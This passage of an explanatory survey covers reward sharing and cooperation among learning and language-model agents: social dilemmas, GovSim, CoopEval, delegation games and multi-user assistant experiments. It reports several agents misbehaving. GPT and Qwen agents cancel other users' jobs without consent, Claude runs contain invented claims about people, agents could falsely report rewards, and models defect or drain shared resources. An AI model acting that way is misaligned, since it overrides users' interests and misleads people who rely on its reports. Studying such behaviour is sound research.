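Defecting gives a player a reward 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two learners that each compare only their own rewards both end up defecting. W, the sum of the two rewards, is then 2, whereas it would be 6 if both cooperated.

### How much sharing is enough

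Suppose the players sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. A player that cooperates gives up a reward of 1, of which it would have kept s. The other player gains 3 and passes on 3(1 − s). Cooperating is therefore better, whatever the other player does, if

3(1 − s) > s, or s < 3/4.

The two options tie at exactly s = 3/4, a threshold that Willis and colleagues call the self-interest level of the game. At s = 1/2 each player would receive half of W, which amounts to a common-interest design, so the players can resolve the dilemma with much less sharing than such a design requires.

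The threshold usually falls as the group grows. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is spread evenly over the other n − 1 players, and each player also divides the rewards it gives away evenly among the others, the share s that each player keeps must be less than 3/(n + 2). Three players can keep up to 3/5 of their rewards, ten players 1/4 and a hundred players about 3 per cent. But if each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a ring, giving away a quarter of its rewards is enough for a ring of any size, provided each player gives that quarter to the player whose cooperation it benefits from.

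### Apples and a dirty river

Payoff tables do not model how a common resource regrows. In 2017 Joel Leibo and co-authors began to study social dilemmas in Markov games, in which agents act in a simulated world over many steps, can cooperate to different degrees, and face some consequences only much later. In 2018 Edward Hughes, Leibo and co-authors introduced a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. They made their agents averse to inequality by penalising unequal rewards. Willis and colleagues explain that this can work when agents are able to punish one another, because an agent that falls behind then has an incentive to punish any agent that takes too much. But the penalty has to be added to the game's own rewards, and an owner who cares only about the harvest has no reason to add it.

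Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the sharing threshold in two games of this kind. Both have seven agents, which earn 1 for each apple they pick:

- In Commons Harvest, apples grow in six patches. The more apples a patch still has, the faster it regrows, but an empty patch never recovers.
- In Clean Up, pollution builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples. Growth stops when pollution reaches 40 per cent, and an agent that is cleaning cannot pick apples.

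The experimenters first trained neural networks on their own rewards alone, adding agents one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive. Groups of five to seven stripped them early and were left with nothing to pick, because each agent now bore a smaller part of the damage it did. The experimenters then made these selfish agents share more and more of their rewards. Average total rewards near the thresholds were:

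| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level, s, the share of its own reward that an agent keeps, at 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. With seven agents, a common-interest design would set s to 1/7, or about 0.14. At s = 0.29, an agent still values an apple it picks 2.5 times as much as one picked by any other agent, but it gives away 71 per cent of the reward from its own apples, which is a large sacrifice for its owner.

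In a further test, agents trained at the threshold earned slightly more than agents trained on the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily learn what its actions achieve when it has a larger stake in its own reward, because a fully shared reward can be too noisy to learn from. The thresholds are rough, as they rest on five training runs per game. They also depend on the starting point, since agents that had not yet learned selfish habits became cooperative at slightly higher values of s.

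Sharing corrected the incentives, but the agents still did not learn to coordinate. The best group in Commons Harvest picked fewer apples than a single agent did alone, so all seven would have earned more if six of them had done nothing and collected their shares. In Clean Up, one agent did learn a specialised role, cleaning the river full-time, picking nothing and receiving a share of the apples the others picked.

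In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1, while eating a green one gives a reward of 2 split among all five agents. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones profits later, when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent should therefore prefer green, so there is no conflict of interest, although the game looks like a dilemma. Sharing rewards did not improve the total. Agents trained in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red, because the benefit of eating green came too late for their learning rule to discover it.

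### Why owners refuse, or share and still fail

A sharing contract needs a currency that all parties value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. The owners must also be free to sign, but an agent working for a real user may have no right to give away that user's gains.

Owners who are free to refuse a contract may still prefer not to sign. In the ten-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives 1/3 to each of the other nine players, while a defector gets 1 for itself. If nine owners sign and their agents cooperate, each of those agents earns 8/3, or about 2.7, while the tenth agent defects and earns 9/3 + 1 = 4. If the tenth owner had signed too, every agent would have earned 3. Each owner therefore hopes that the other nine will sign without it, unless the contract is void when anyone refuses.

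Even if everyone signs, the contract can divide only what the parties can measure. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied partners whose individual efforts nobody can observe, so their pay can depend only on their joint output. He showed that no rule that divides exactly that output among the partners can make efficient effort an equilibrium.

Suppose ten partners split their output equally. Each chooses an effort e, which adds e to the output and costs the partner e²/2. The partner receives only a tenth of what its own effort adds, so it chooses e to maximise e/10 − e²/2, which gives e = 0.1. Output is then 1, total costs are 0.05, and the surplus W is 0.95. The surplus would be largest if each partner chose e = 1, with output of 10, costs of 5 and a surplus of 5. The price of anarchy is therefore 0.95/5 = 0.19.

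Unequal shares or a more complicated rule would not help, for a reason that Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works out in detail:

1. Suppose output falls slightly short of the efficient level, by an amount ε. Any one of the partners could have caused this, and nobody can tell which.
2. To deter every partner, the rule must cut each one's pay by at least what that partner would have saved by slacking.
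3. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs a partner exactly as much as it adds to output, so the saving is about ε.
4. The ten pay cuts must therefore add up to about 10ε. But the rule pays out exactly the output, so total pay falls by only ε.

The partners can avoid this problem by dropping the requirement to pay everything out. For example, each could receive 0.9 if output reaches 10, and nothing otherwise. A partner that slacked would then save at most 0.5 in effort and lose 0.9, so e = 1 becomes an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to work, since a partner working alone would bear an effort cost of 50 to reach the target. If output came to 9.9, the partners would be tempted to split it anyway, so someone else has to be entitled to the money. Holmstrom therefore expects firms with outside owners to have an advantage over partnerships. The theorem also assumes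 that partners value money at a constant rate. Rasmusen (1987) shows that an efficient rule that pays out everything can exist if risk-averse partners are either wealthy enough or risk averse enough.

Software agents often have no private cost of effort. An agent that cleans the river loses only the apples it could have picked in the meantime, and its reward already reflects that loss. A contract that shares rewards therefore shares the costs as well. If each of the ten partners received a tenth of the output minus a tenth of everyone's costs, its payoff would be W/10 and it would choose e = 1. The problem returns if each owner pays for all the computing time its agent uses but receives only a tenth of the benefit. The owner will then buy too little, unless the others can meter the computing time and share the bill.

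### Agents that learn how much to share

The contracts so far fix s in advance, so someone has to work out the threshold first. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets the agents find a suitable amount of sharing while they learn to play. An agent's loss is its reward with the sign reversed, and each agent decides how to divide its loss among all the agents, including itself. The shares always add up to the original loss, so dividing it doesn't change the total reward.

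1. Each agent starts out almost entirely selfish, keeping 99 per cent of its loss.
2. It tries a slightly different division for a random number of training steps.
3. If the loss it now bears, including the parts it receives from others, rose during the trial, it shifts its division in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves the division as it was.

Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the price of anarchy. Nobody can compute the price of anarchy for a large game, so they use a local version that compares only the joint choices along the path the agents are currently taking. They prove an upper bound on this local version that each agent can estimate from its own loss. The bound rises when an agent's loss increases despite its efforts to reduce it, as happens when other agents' moves hurt that agent.

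D3C was tested in five games. In one, four drivers share a road network in which each trip takes 65 minutes. Adding a shortcut raises the time to 80 minutes for selfish drivers, as in Braess's paradox, while drivers using D3C stayed close to 65 on average. In another, two agents collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is of the other agent's type, the other agent loses 2. The agents came close to the best total, although in some runs both became more selfish for a while and took each other's coins before cooperating again.

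The most informative test was a five-agent version of Clean Up, in which D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. When agents were trained directly on the total reward, three always ended up eating apples and two cleaning, so the cleaners' owners would have got nothing. Agents using D3C took turns and all earned something, which makes the arrangement easier for owners to accept. But Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that the total reward is conserved. D3C also relies on agents reporting their rewards to one another, and an owner who wants to share less could have their agent report false ones.

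An owner can sometimes gain from a less selfish agent without any contract. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of learners that play each other many times. In each round, a player can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A strategy specifies how likely a player is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. Selfish learners try small random changes to their strategies and keep those that raise their own payoff. Of 100,000 selfish pairs, only about 6 per cent ended up cooperating, and the great majority settled on constant defection.

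McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the two selfish learners. When the two players earn about the same, the new learner keeps changes to its strategy that raise their total payoff. Otherwise, it keeps changes that narrow the gap. Most pairs ended up cooperating, although the other learner was still selfish. Starting from mutual defection, the new learner occasionally cooperates, even though this lowers its own payoff, until it finds a strategy that rewards cooperation and refuses to cooperate with a defector. The selfish learner's best response is then to cooperate.

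The selfish learning rule does not last in most of the classical games McAvoy and colleagues examined if owners can replace a rule that earns them too little. This holds when owners change rules much more slowly than the agents change strategies, but selfish learning wins when both change at a similar pace. The result also concerns pairs of agents, whereas an agent fishing a lake with many boats cannot single out one of them by fishing less or more, because whatever it does to the stock affects them all.

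### Language models as fishermen

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and co-authors introduced GovSim, a simulation in which a small group of language-model agents shares a lake, a pasture or a river. The agents alternate between harvesting simultaneously and talking freely, according to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that the pool holds up to 100 units, that what remains after each harvest doubles, up to that limit, and that the pool collapses if it falls below 5. A run lasts at most 12 rounds.

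A full pool of 100 units can supply 50 a round, because the 50 left over double to 100. Five agents taking 10 each would harvest 600 units in 12 rounds. If they emptied the pool in the first round, they would get only 100. Suppose one agent takes 11 instead of 10. The remaining 49 units grow to 98, so the group must take two fewer in the next round for the pool to refill. If the five agents split that loss equally, the agent that took 11 gains 1 unit now and loses 0.4 later. By the earlier calculation, it would stop gaining from the extra unit if it kept 2/5 of its harvest or less. A common-interest design would leave it 1/5.

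Only a few of the models that Piatti and co-authors tested sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. This inability differs from selfishness, because a selfish agent that looks far enough ahead may hold back for its own sake, particularly if the others would respond to overfishing by taking more.

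In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations. Four copies of one model each run a household with solar power. Together they need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 and renews itself fastest when half full. Each agent is instructed to keep its own electricity on throughout the run and warned that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but none is asked to protect the reserve. The agents cannot communicate or see what the others take.

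When the reserve could renew itself as fast as the households drew on it, all three models tested (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3) preserved it. When demand exceeded the fastest possible renewal, they could still have saved it by switching off appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus, but they drained it. The experimenters compared this with a calculated equilibrium among households that care only about their own service. The figures are the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level:

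| | Demand 1.1 times peak renewal | Demand 1.2 times peak renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The three models | 0.13–0.36 | 0.39–0.58 |
| Selfish households, next round counts 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish households, next round counts 90% | 0.36 | 0.58 |

In the calculations, selfish households keep the reserve healthy if they are patient. The models behaved like impatient households, for whom service ten rounds ahead counts about a third as much as service now. The models' utilities differed from W, but that difference alone would not have emptied the reserve. However, the calculated households know exactly how the reserve works, and a model that misjudged how fast it recovers would look just as impatient.

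### Institutions for models that defect

Real fishing communities often manage their stocks with rules and penalties. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five GovSim agents do the same. After each harvest, the agents discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for an excessive catch, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five agents. They readily draft rules that would save the group by removing members, but almost never pass them.

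*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares institutions more systematically. Six models played four small social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors (2025) had found that models trained to reason were more inclined to free-ride. In *CoopEval*, the recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it did so less often in the public goods game.

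Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, for example to cooperate only if everyone else has handed over theirs.
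- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

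| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | – |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both players cooperate until one defects, and defect from then on, a defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round. A player gains nothing on average by defecting if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, and here it was 0.8. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium the models will reach. Reputation did badly partly because the models were more suspicious of a partner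 with a record of cooperating than of one with no record.

Selection is harmful without a mechanism because it removes the models that cooperate. When a mechanism is available, selection instead removes models that fail to use it, such as GPT-4o, which sometimes chose at random to remain unpredictable. Contracts are a more flexible form of reward sharing, and the recent models wrote workable ones most of the time. However, the experimenters' program enforced every payment, an advantage that real owners lack. The games were also very small, with at most four options per player and no shared stock to deplete.

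### Too little use instead of too much

Groups of models can also leave a resource unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one job each and a single round to finish it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. The status report still listed A as down, but every agent also saw a record of a successful request there. Four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A, which processed six jobs while B went unused.

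The agents did not share a payoff, since each had instructions to complete only its own job, but they were not in a social dilemma either. If eight agents are at A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of completing its job there but is certain to complete it at B, and choosing B raises the total from six completed jobs to seven. Whenever one server has room and the other does not, choosing the one with room is better for both the agent and W. The utilities are therefore not misaligned, and the same was true in the same researchers' test with two identical roads.

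The agents crowded onto one server because all nine read the same prompt and so made the same choice. If each had independently picked server A with probability 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues tried adding a random number to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. This raised the number of jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had favoured the smaller server. In a follow-up test, Sol completed 7.3 jobs when the nine numbers differed and only 5.1 when they were all the same. The numbers made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which kept crowding onto A. For these two models, the crowding did no harm if only six jobs were waiting or if a second round remained, because A could then handle all the work alone.

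## AI agents that serve different users

A software assistant that books, bids or schedules for one person is supposed to work for that person. It also often holds information the person would not want others to have, such as the highest price they would pay or the medical reason for an appointment. Both facts make a common-interest design difficult. If the global objective W is the total benefit to all users, an agent that maximised W would sometimes have to act against its own user's interests, and it could not calculate W without the other users' private information.

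### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation as two games with the same options. One game has the agents' payoffs and the other has their users' payoffs, but only the agents choose. Users can lose out through a failure of control, where an agent does not pursue what its user wants, or a failure of cooperation, where agents that do serve their users get in one another's way.

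In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beach road. Each car gets a utility of 6 from the autobahn or 2 from the beach road, but loses 3 if both take the autobahn or 2 if both take the beach road. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other takes the autobahn, 6 against 0 if it takes the beach road), so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, their total would have been 8 instead of 6. When each car's utility exactly matches its passengers' preferences, this loss of 2 is due entirely to the cars' failure to cooperate.

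Suppose the first passenger has the opposite taste, and values the beach road at 6 and the autobahn at 2, with the same penalties. Their car still takes the autobahn, so they get 2 − 3 = −1 and the other passenger gets 3. A car that shared the first passenger's taste would take the beach road, and both passengers would get 6. The two passengers therefore lose a combined 10, entirely because of a failure of control.

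Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each of which equals 1 at its best:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's utility with its user's, after shifting both to an average of zero and scaling them to the same size. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. With their experiments' way of measuring distance, the first car scores 1 in the first version of the example and 0.16 in the second.
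- **Individual capability** is how far an agent gets from its worst available response towards its best one.
- **Collective alignment** measures how close the agents' utilities are to their combined welfare.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their optimum. Cars that averaged 3.5, halfway between 3 and 4, would score 0.5.

If the agents' utilities are on the same relative scale as their users', the users' average loss compared with their optimum is at most

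c₁ × misalignment + c₂ × [(w₀ − w₁) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)].

Misalignment is the sum of the agents' shortfalls in individual alignment, and CC is collective capability. The agents' average utility is w* at their optimum, w₀ at their worst equilibrium, and w₁ at the worst outcome they can reach when each makes mistakes of its usual size. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the scale of the payoffs. The price of anarchy expresses the loss w* − w₀ as a ratio, and the formula shows how much of that loss good cooperation can recover.

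The scale of the agents' utilities matters even if every agent ranks outcomes exactly as its user does and the agents cooperate perfectly to maximise their total utility. If one agent expresses its user's preferences in numbers ten times as large as the others', the group will favour that user.

To test the bound, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes and changed one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The users' welfare rose with every measure, but more steeply with alignment than with capability, perhaps because coordination is easy in such small games. The bound was looser in larger games. Alignment was also much easier than capability to estimate from observed play. A poor result can come from weak agents or from poor cooperation between strong ones, and an observer can tell which only by watching the agents act both alone and together.

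### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, made a comparison of this kind with language models. They gave the same work to a single coordinator that served all the users and to a team with one agent per user. Some teams could exchange messages and others, the silent teams, could not. The experimenters used up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Their 77 scenarios belong to four environments:

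- **Shared budget (25 scenarios):** agents for 4 to 16 researchers run jobs overnight on a common budget of tokens, the units of text that language models process.
- **Merge queue (3 scenarios):** agents for four programmers try to get code changes tested and merged before a release deadline, using one or two shared test machines.
- **Clinic (24 scenarios):** agents for 17 to 52 callers deal with a clinic whose calendar is full, and some of the callers need urgent appointments.
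- **Personal assistant (25 scenarios):** agents for 4, 8 or 16 people arrange a shared meal or trip.

One of the shared-budget scenarios shows how mild the conflicts can be. Four researchers have jobs that need a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for evidence that will decide a product launch. Viktor wants 54 million for a paper, but his later runs add less than the first few. Omar's 72 million are for routine checks, and he tells his agent to drop as many as necessary. Rosa needs 90 million and says Friday would be fine.

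Omar's and Rosa's agents could therefore cancel everything without letting their users down. That would leave 126 million tokens of work for a budget of 100 million, and dropping about half of Viktor's runs would bring the total within budget. But all the jobs start automatically. If no agent intervenes, the jobs use up the budget in about five hours, before any of them has finished.

Averaged over the shared-budget scenarios, the groups completed the following percentages of the highest possible value:

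| | Silent team | Team that could talk | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 7 | 30 | 64 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2 | 12 | 32 |

Many agents never took an action, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Larger teams also spent more on work that never finished, and in a statistical analysis this spending accounted for much of their lower scores.

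Other agents did too much. The cluster's rules let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent that respected the other users' jobs could leave the group worse off. (Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against people's.)

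Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good per token. This raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In groups of four and eight, teams whose lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value did better than the coordinator. But the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, so some of the lead's advantage may come from a clearer statement of W.

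### Queues, appointments and shared orders

The gap was smaller in the merge queue. Teams of Opus 5 agents merged 81 per cent of the achievable value, compared with 92 per cent for the coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 93 per cent. In one scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes on a test machine that is available for only 105. Under their notes, the agents were already supposed to merge the most valuable set and let the least critical change wait, so this part of their instructions matched W. But the teams did not settle on an order. Among pairs of merged changes, the more valuable one came first 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinator.

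In the clinic, an urgent patient can get an appointment only if an agent moves a routine one. An attempt counts as a success if the urgent patient has an appointment before their deadline and the displaced patient has a new one. In half of the scenarios, a single call contains all the facts that make a case urgent. In the rest, the facts are scattered over two to five calls. The success rates, in per cent, were:

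| | Scattered: team | Scattered: coordinator | One call: team | One call: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 70.2 | 84.6 | 71.1 | 83.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 44.8 | 59.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.9 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.9 | 70.2 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.9 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 92.1 |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap disappeared when one call included all the facts, which suggests that their teams mainly had trouble combining information. By contrast, in 80 per cent of the scattered cases Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the urgent facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department.

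All of these teams could read shared patient notes, and for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, teams that could also send messages did no better than silent teams. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0 per cent of cases, while those that could send messages succeeded in 69.5 per cent.

In the personal-assistant scenarios, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request in the final order or booking about twice as often as teams that could talk, and silent teams rarely did. In 94 to 99 per cent of runs, the agent that placed the final order had been sent the request. But the system delivered messages between an agent's turns, and the request reached the agent's working context before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. The agent honoured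 the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it had arrived before the order, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it had not.

In most runs, at least one agent also made an edit that contradicted the request, such as removing the dish. More than half of the runs with Claude models contained an invented claim about somebody, according to a language-model judge. Paliskara and colleagues do not establish that either behaviour caused the gap.

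### How much of the gap comes from differing goals?

Changing the agents' instructions closed the gap in two of the environments, although each agent still served its own user:

| | Team, per cent | Team with new instructions | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge queue, Opus 5 | 81 | 97 | 92 |
| Merge queue, Sonnet 5 | 78 | 97 | 93 |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 70.5 | 95.3 | 84.3 |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 65.3 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

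In the merge queue experiment, the experimenters told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead that announced which change to drop. Without the lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew only the order, and Sonnet 5 agents did about as well when they were also told to drop the last change. This is weak evidence about goals, because an order of priority is most of what an agent needs to know about W.

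The clinic is a better test. Agents were told not to refer urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on relevant facts even if they came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. None of these rules requires an agent to weigh its caller's needs against another caller's. But the first rule changes what the agent counts as a good result for its caller, bringing that closer to what the experimenters scored. The coordinator's figures are for its original instructions, so the table does not show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator.

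The cleanest evidence comes from the personal assistants. The experimenters reran failed team runs with a technical check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read all its messages, but did not change anyone's goals. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of reruns with the check and 45.5 per cent without it. Sonnet 5 teams did so in 62.3 and 30.3 per cent, respectively. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

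Part of the loss therefore comes from poor coordination and follow-through, as it did for the fifty agents that all avoided the same empty road. But Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that compete only subtly and leave room for useful compromises, so their results are weaker evidence about users whose interests are sharply opposed.

### Asking agents to put the system first

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a conflict that is harder to avoid. Five agents produce images, text, video, code and speech on a shared server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each requests between 2 and 8 units, and the quality of its output rises with the power it receives. If the total request T exceeds 20, each agent receives only

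request × (20/T)².

If every agent requests 4, each receives 4. If one agent requests 8 instead, T rises to 24 and that agent receives 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6, while the others drop to about 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each receives 2, and half of the server's capacity is wasted. Even then, an agent that went back to 4 would receive only about 1.2. For an agent that cares only about its own output, requesting 8 is the best response whatever the others do. The game is a social dilemma like the shared lake in GovSim, except that the damage lasts only one round.

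The experimenters gave every agent two goals, to produce good output and to avoid triggering the cut, and varied only which goal took priority. Prompts that put the system's limit first, or that didn't rank the goals, led to less waste than prompts that put the agent's own output first. But cuts still occurred with all three types of prompt. After each round, the agents saw reports of the allocations and losses, yet some never lowered their requests. Huang and colleagues conclude that these agents were relying on others to request less.

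A lack of coordination could also explain the results under the prompt that put the system first. An agent that wants above all to keep T at 20 or below still does not know which agents should cut back, and the five agents had no direct channel for agreeing on this. The experiment does not separate this problem from selfishness, and it ran only three repetitions of five rounds for each prompt. A fixed limit of 4 units per agent would prevent the cuts, but it would waste capacity whenever one agent needed more and another needed less.

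### When two goals cannot both be met

Some of the loss remains however well the agents coordinate, because their users want different things. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, calculate this remainder for a simple model of two agents that take turns to revise the same answer. The answer is a list of numbers, and each agent has its own target. On its turn, an agent makes the change

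new answer = old answer − η × S × (old answer − target),

where η is the size of the step. The matrix S depends on the examples in the agent's prompt and determines how strongly the agent pulls in each direction.

When the answer is a single number, S is the strength of an agent's pull toward its target. Suppose agent 1 has a target of 0 and a strength of 3, and agent 2 has a target of 10 and a strength of 1. If the steps are small, the answer settles near 2.5, where the two pulls balance (3 × 2.5 = 1 × 7.5). This is a quarter of the gap between the targets away from agent 1's target and three quarters away from agent 2's. When the answer is a list of numbers, the same rule holds separately along each principal direction, provided the two agents' S matrices share those directions.

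The remaining error grows with the angle θ between the targets. If both targets have length 1 and the agents pull equally in every direction, the answer settles halfway between the targets and each agent's error is sin(θ/2). This is about 0.05 at 6 degrees, 0.71 at 90 degrees and almost 1 at 174 degrees. Unequal pulls shift error from one agent to the other. Cosentino and colleagues prove general bounds that also rise with the angle.

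This error results from a compromise between the agents. Each agent takes steps that reduce its own loss, and when the steps are small, the answer settles where the sum of the two losses is lowest. If W is minus that sum, a common-interest design would lead to the same answer. Coordinating could not reduce the sum further, though either agent could reduce its own loss while increasing the other's. Cosentino and colleagues show that an agent with no fixed target can help the other reach its goal in a single step by choosing a new target for itself at each turn.

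Most of the experiments used very small agents, which were one-layer transformers with simplified attention, trained to imitate this step-by-step procedure on linear regression problems. The researchers also ran GPT-5 mini on such problems, but gave it the formula for each step. They caution that the results do not directly explain how language models collaborate on open-ended reasoning, writing or programming. Users' wishes also do not normally come as lists of numbers, so nobody can simply measure the angle between them.

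### Misleading one's own agent

A coordinator could choose a compromise for everybody, but it needs information from all the users, and they have to trust it. In the shared-budget scenario, the coordinator's instructions described every researcher's jobs and how much depended on them. Competing firms might refuse to give a shared agent such details. Those that agreed would have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their jobs were if the coordinator used their claims to set priorities.

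Users can gain by misinforming their own agents even when each agent serves only one user, as Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. In their model, users tell their agents what they want at the start and take no part in the play. The agents then play a game repeatedly and minimise regret, which means that in the long run they do about as well as they would have done with the best single option in hindsight.

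In one example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit really costs either firm 0.5 to make. Each firm reports a cost to its agent, and the agents then learn how much to produce:

| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (both true) | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
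| 0.375 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If firm 1 reports a cost below the true one, its agent produces more than would be sensible given firm 2's original output. But firm 2's agent learns to produce less in response, and firm 1 gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. The user can foresee this adaptation and exploit it, but firm 1's agent could not find the strategy itself because it looks for the best response to what the other agent does without considering how that agent will adapt.

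Firm 2 has the same incentive. The last row shows the equilibrium between the two users, in which both firms earn less than if both had been honest. Their total profit falls from 0.056 to 0.040, so W falls if it includes only the firms' interests. But buyers get more of the product at a lower price, and if W includes their gains, it rises from 0.111 to 0.120.

How misreporting affects the users depends on the game. Kolumbus and Nisan give another example in which both users end up better off than if they had been honest. In a class of games resembling matching pennies, each user usually has a reason to misreport, but in equilibrium both earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest.

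In the terms of delegation games, such a user deliberately lowers the individual alignment of their own agent. An agent that doesn't pursue its user's real preferences is therefore not always badly built. The analysis assumes that users can predict how the other agents will learn. It covers regret-minimising algorithms over a long run of play and does not test language models.

### Payments that reward honesty

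In theory, a coordinator can make honesty the best policy by charging users for the effect they have on one another. The classic method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG:

1. Every user reports how much each possible outcome is worth to them.
2. The coordinator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value.
3. Each user pays the loss that their presence causes the others, which is the highest total the others could have had without them minus what the others get at the chosen outcome.

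Suppose a server has room for two jobs, and three users value theirs at 10, 7 and 4. The coordinator runs the first two. Without the first user, the other two would get a total of 7 + 4 = 11. With the first user, they get 7, so the first user pays the difference of 4. By the same calculation, the second user also pays 4. If the third user claimed a value of 8, their job would run instead of the second user's, but they would pay 7 for a job worth 4 to them.

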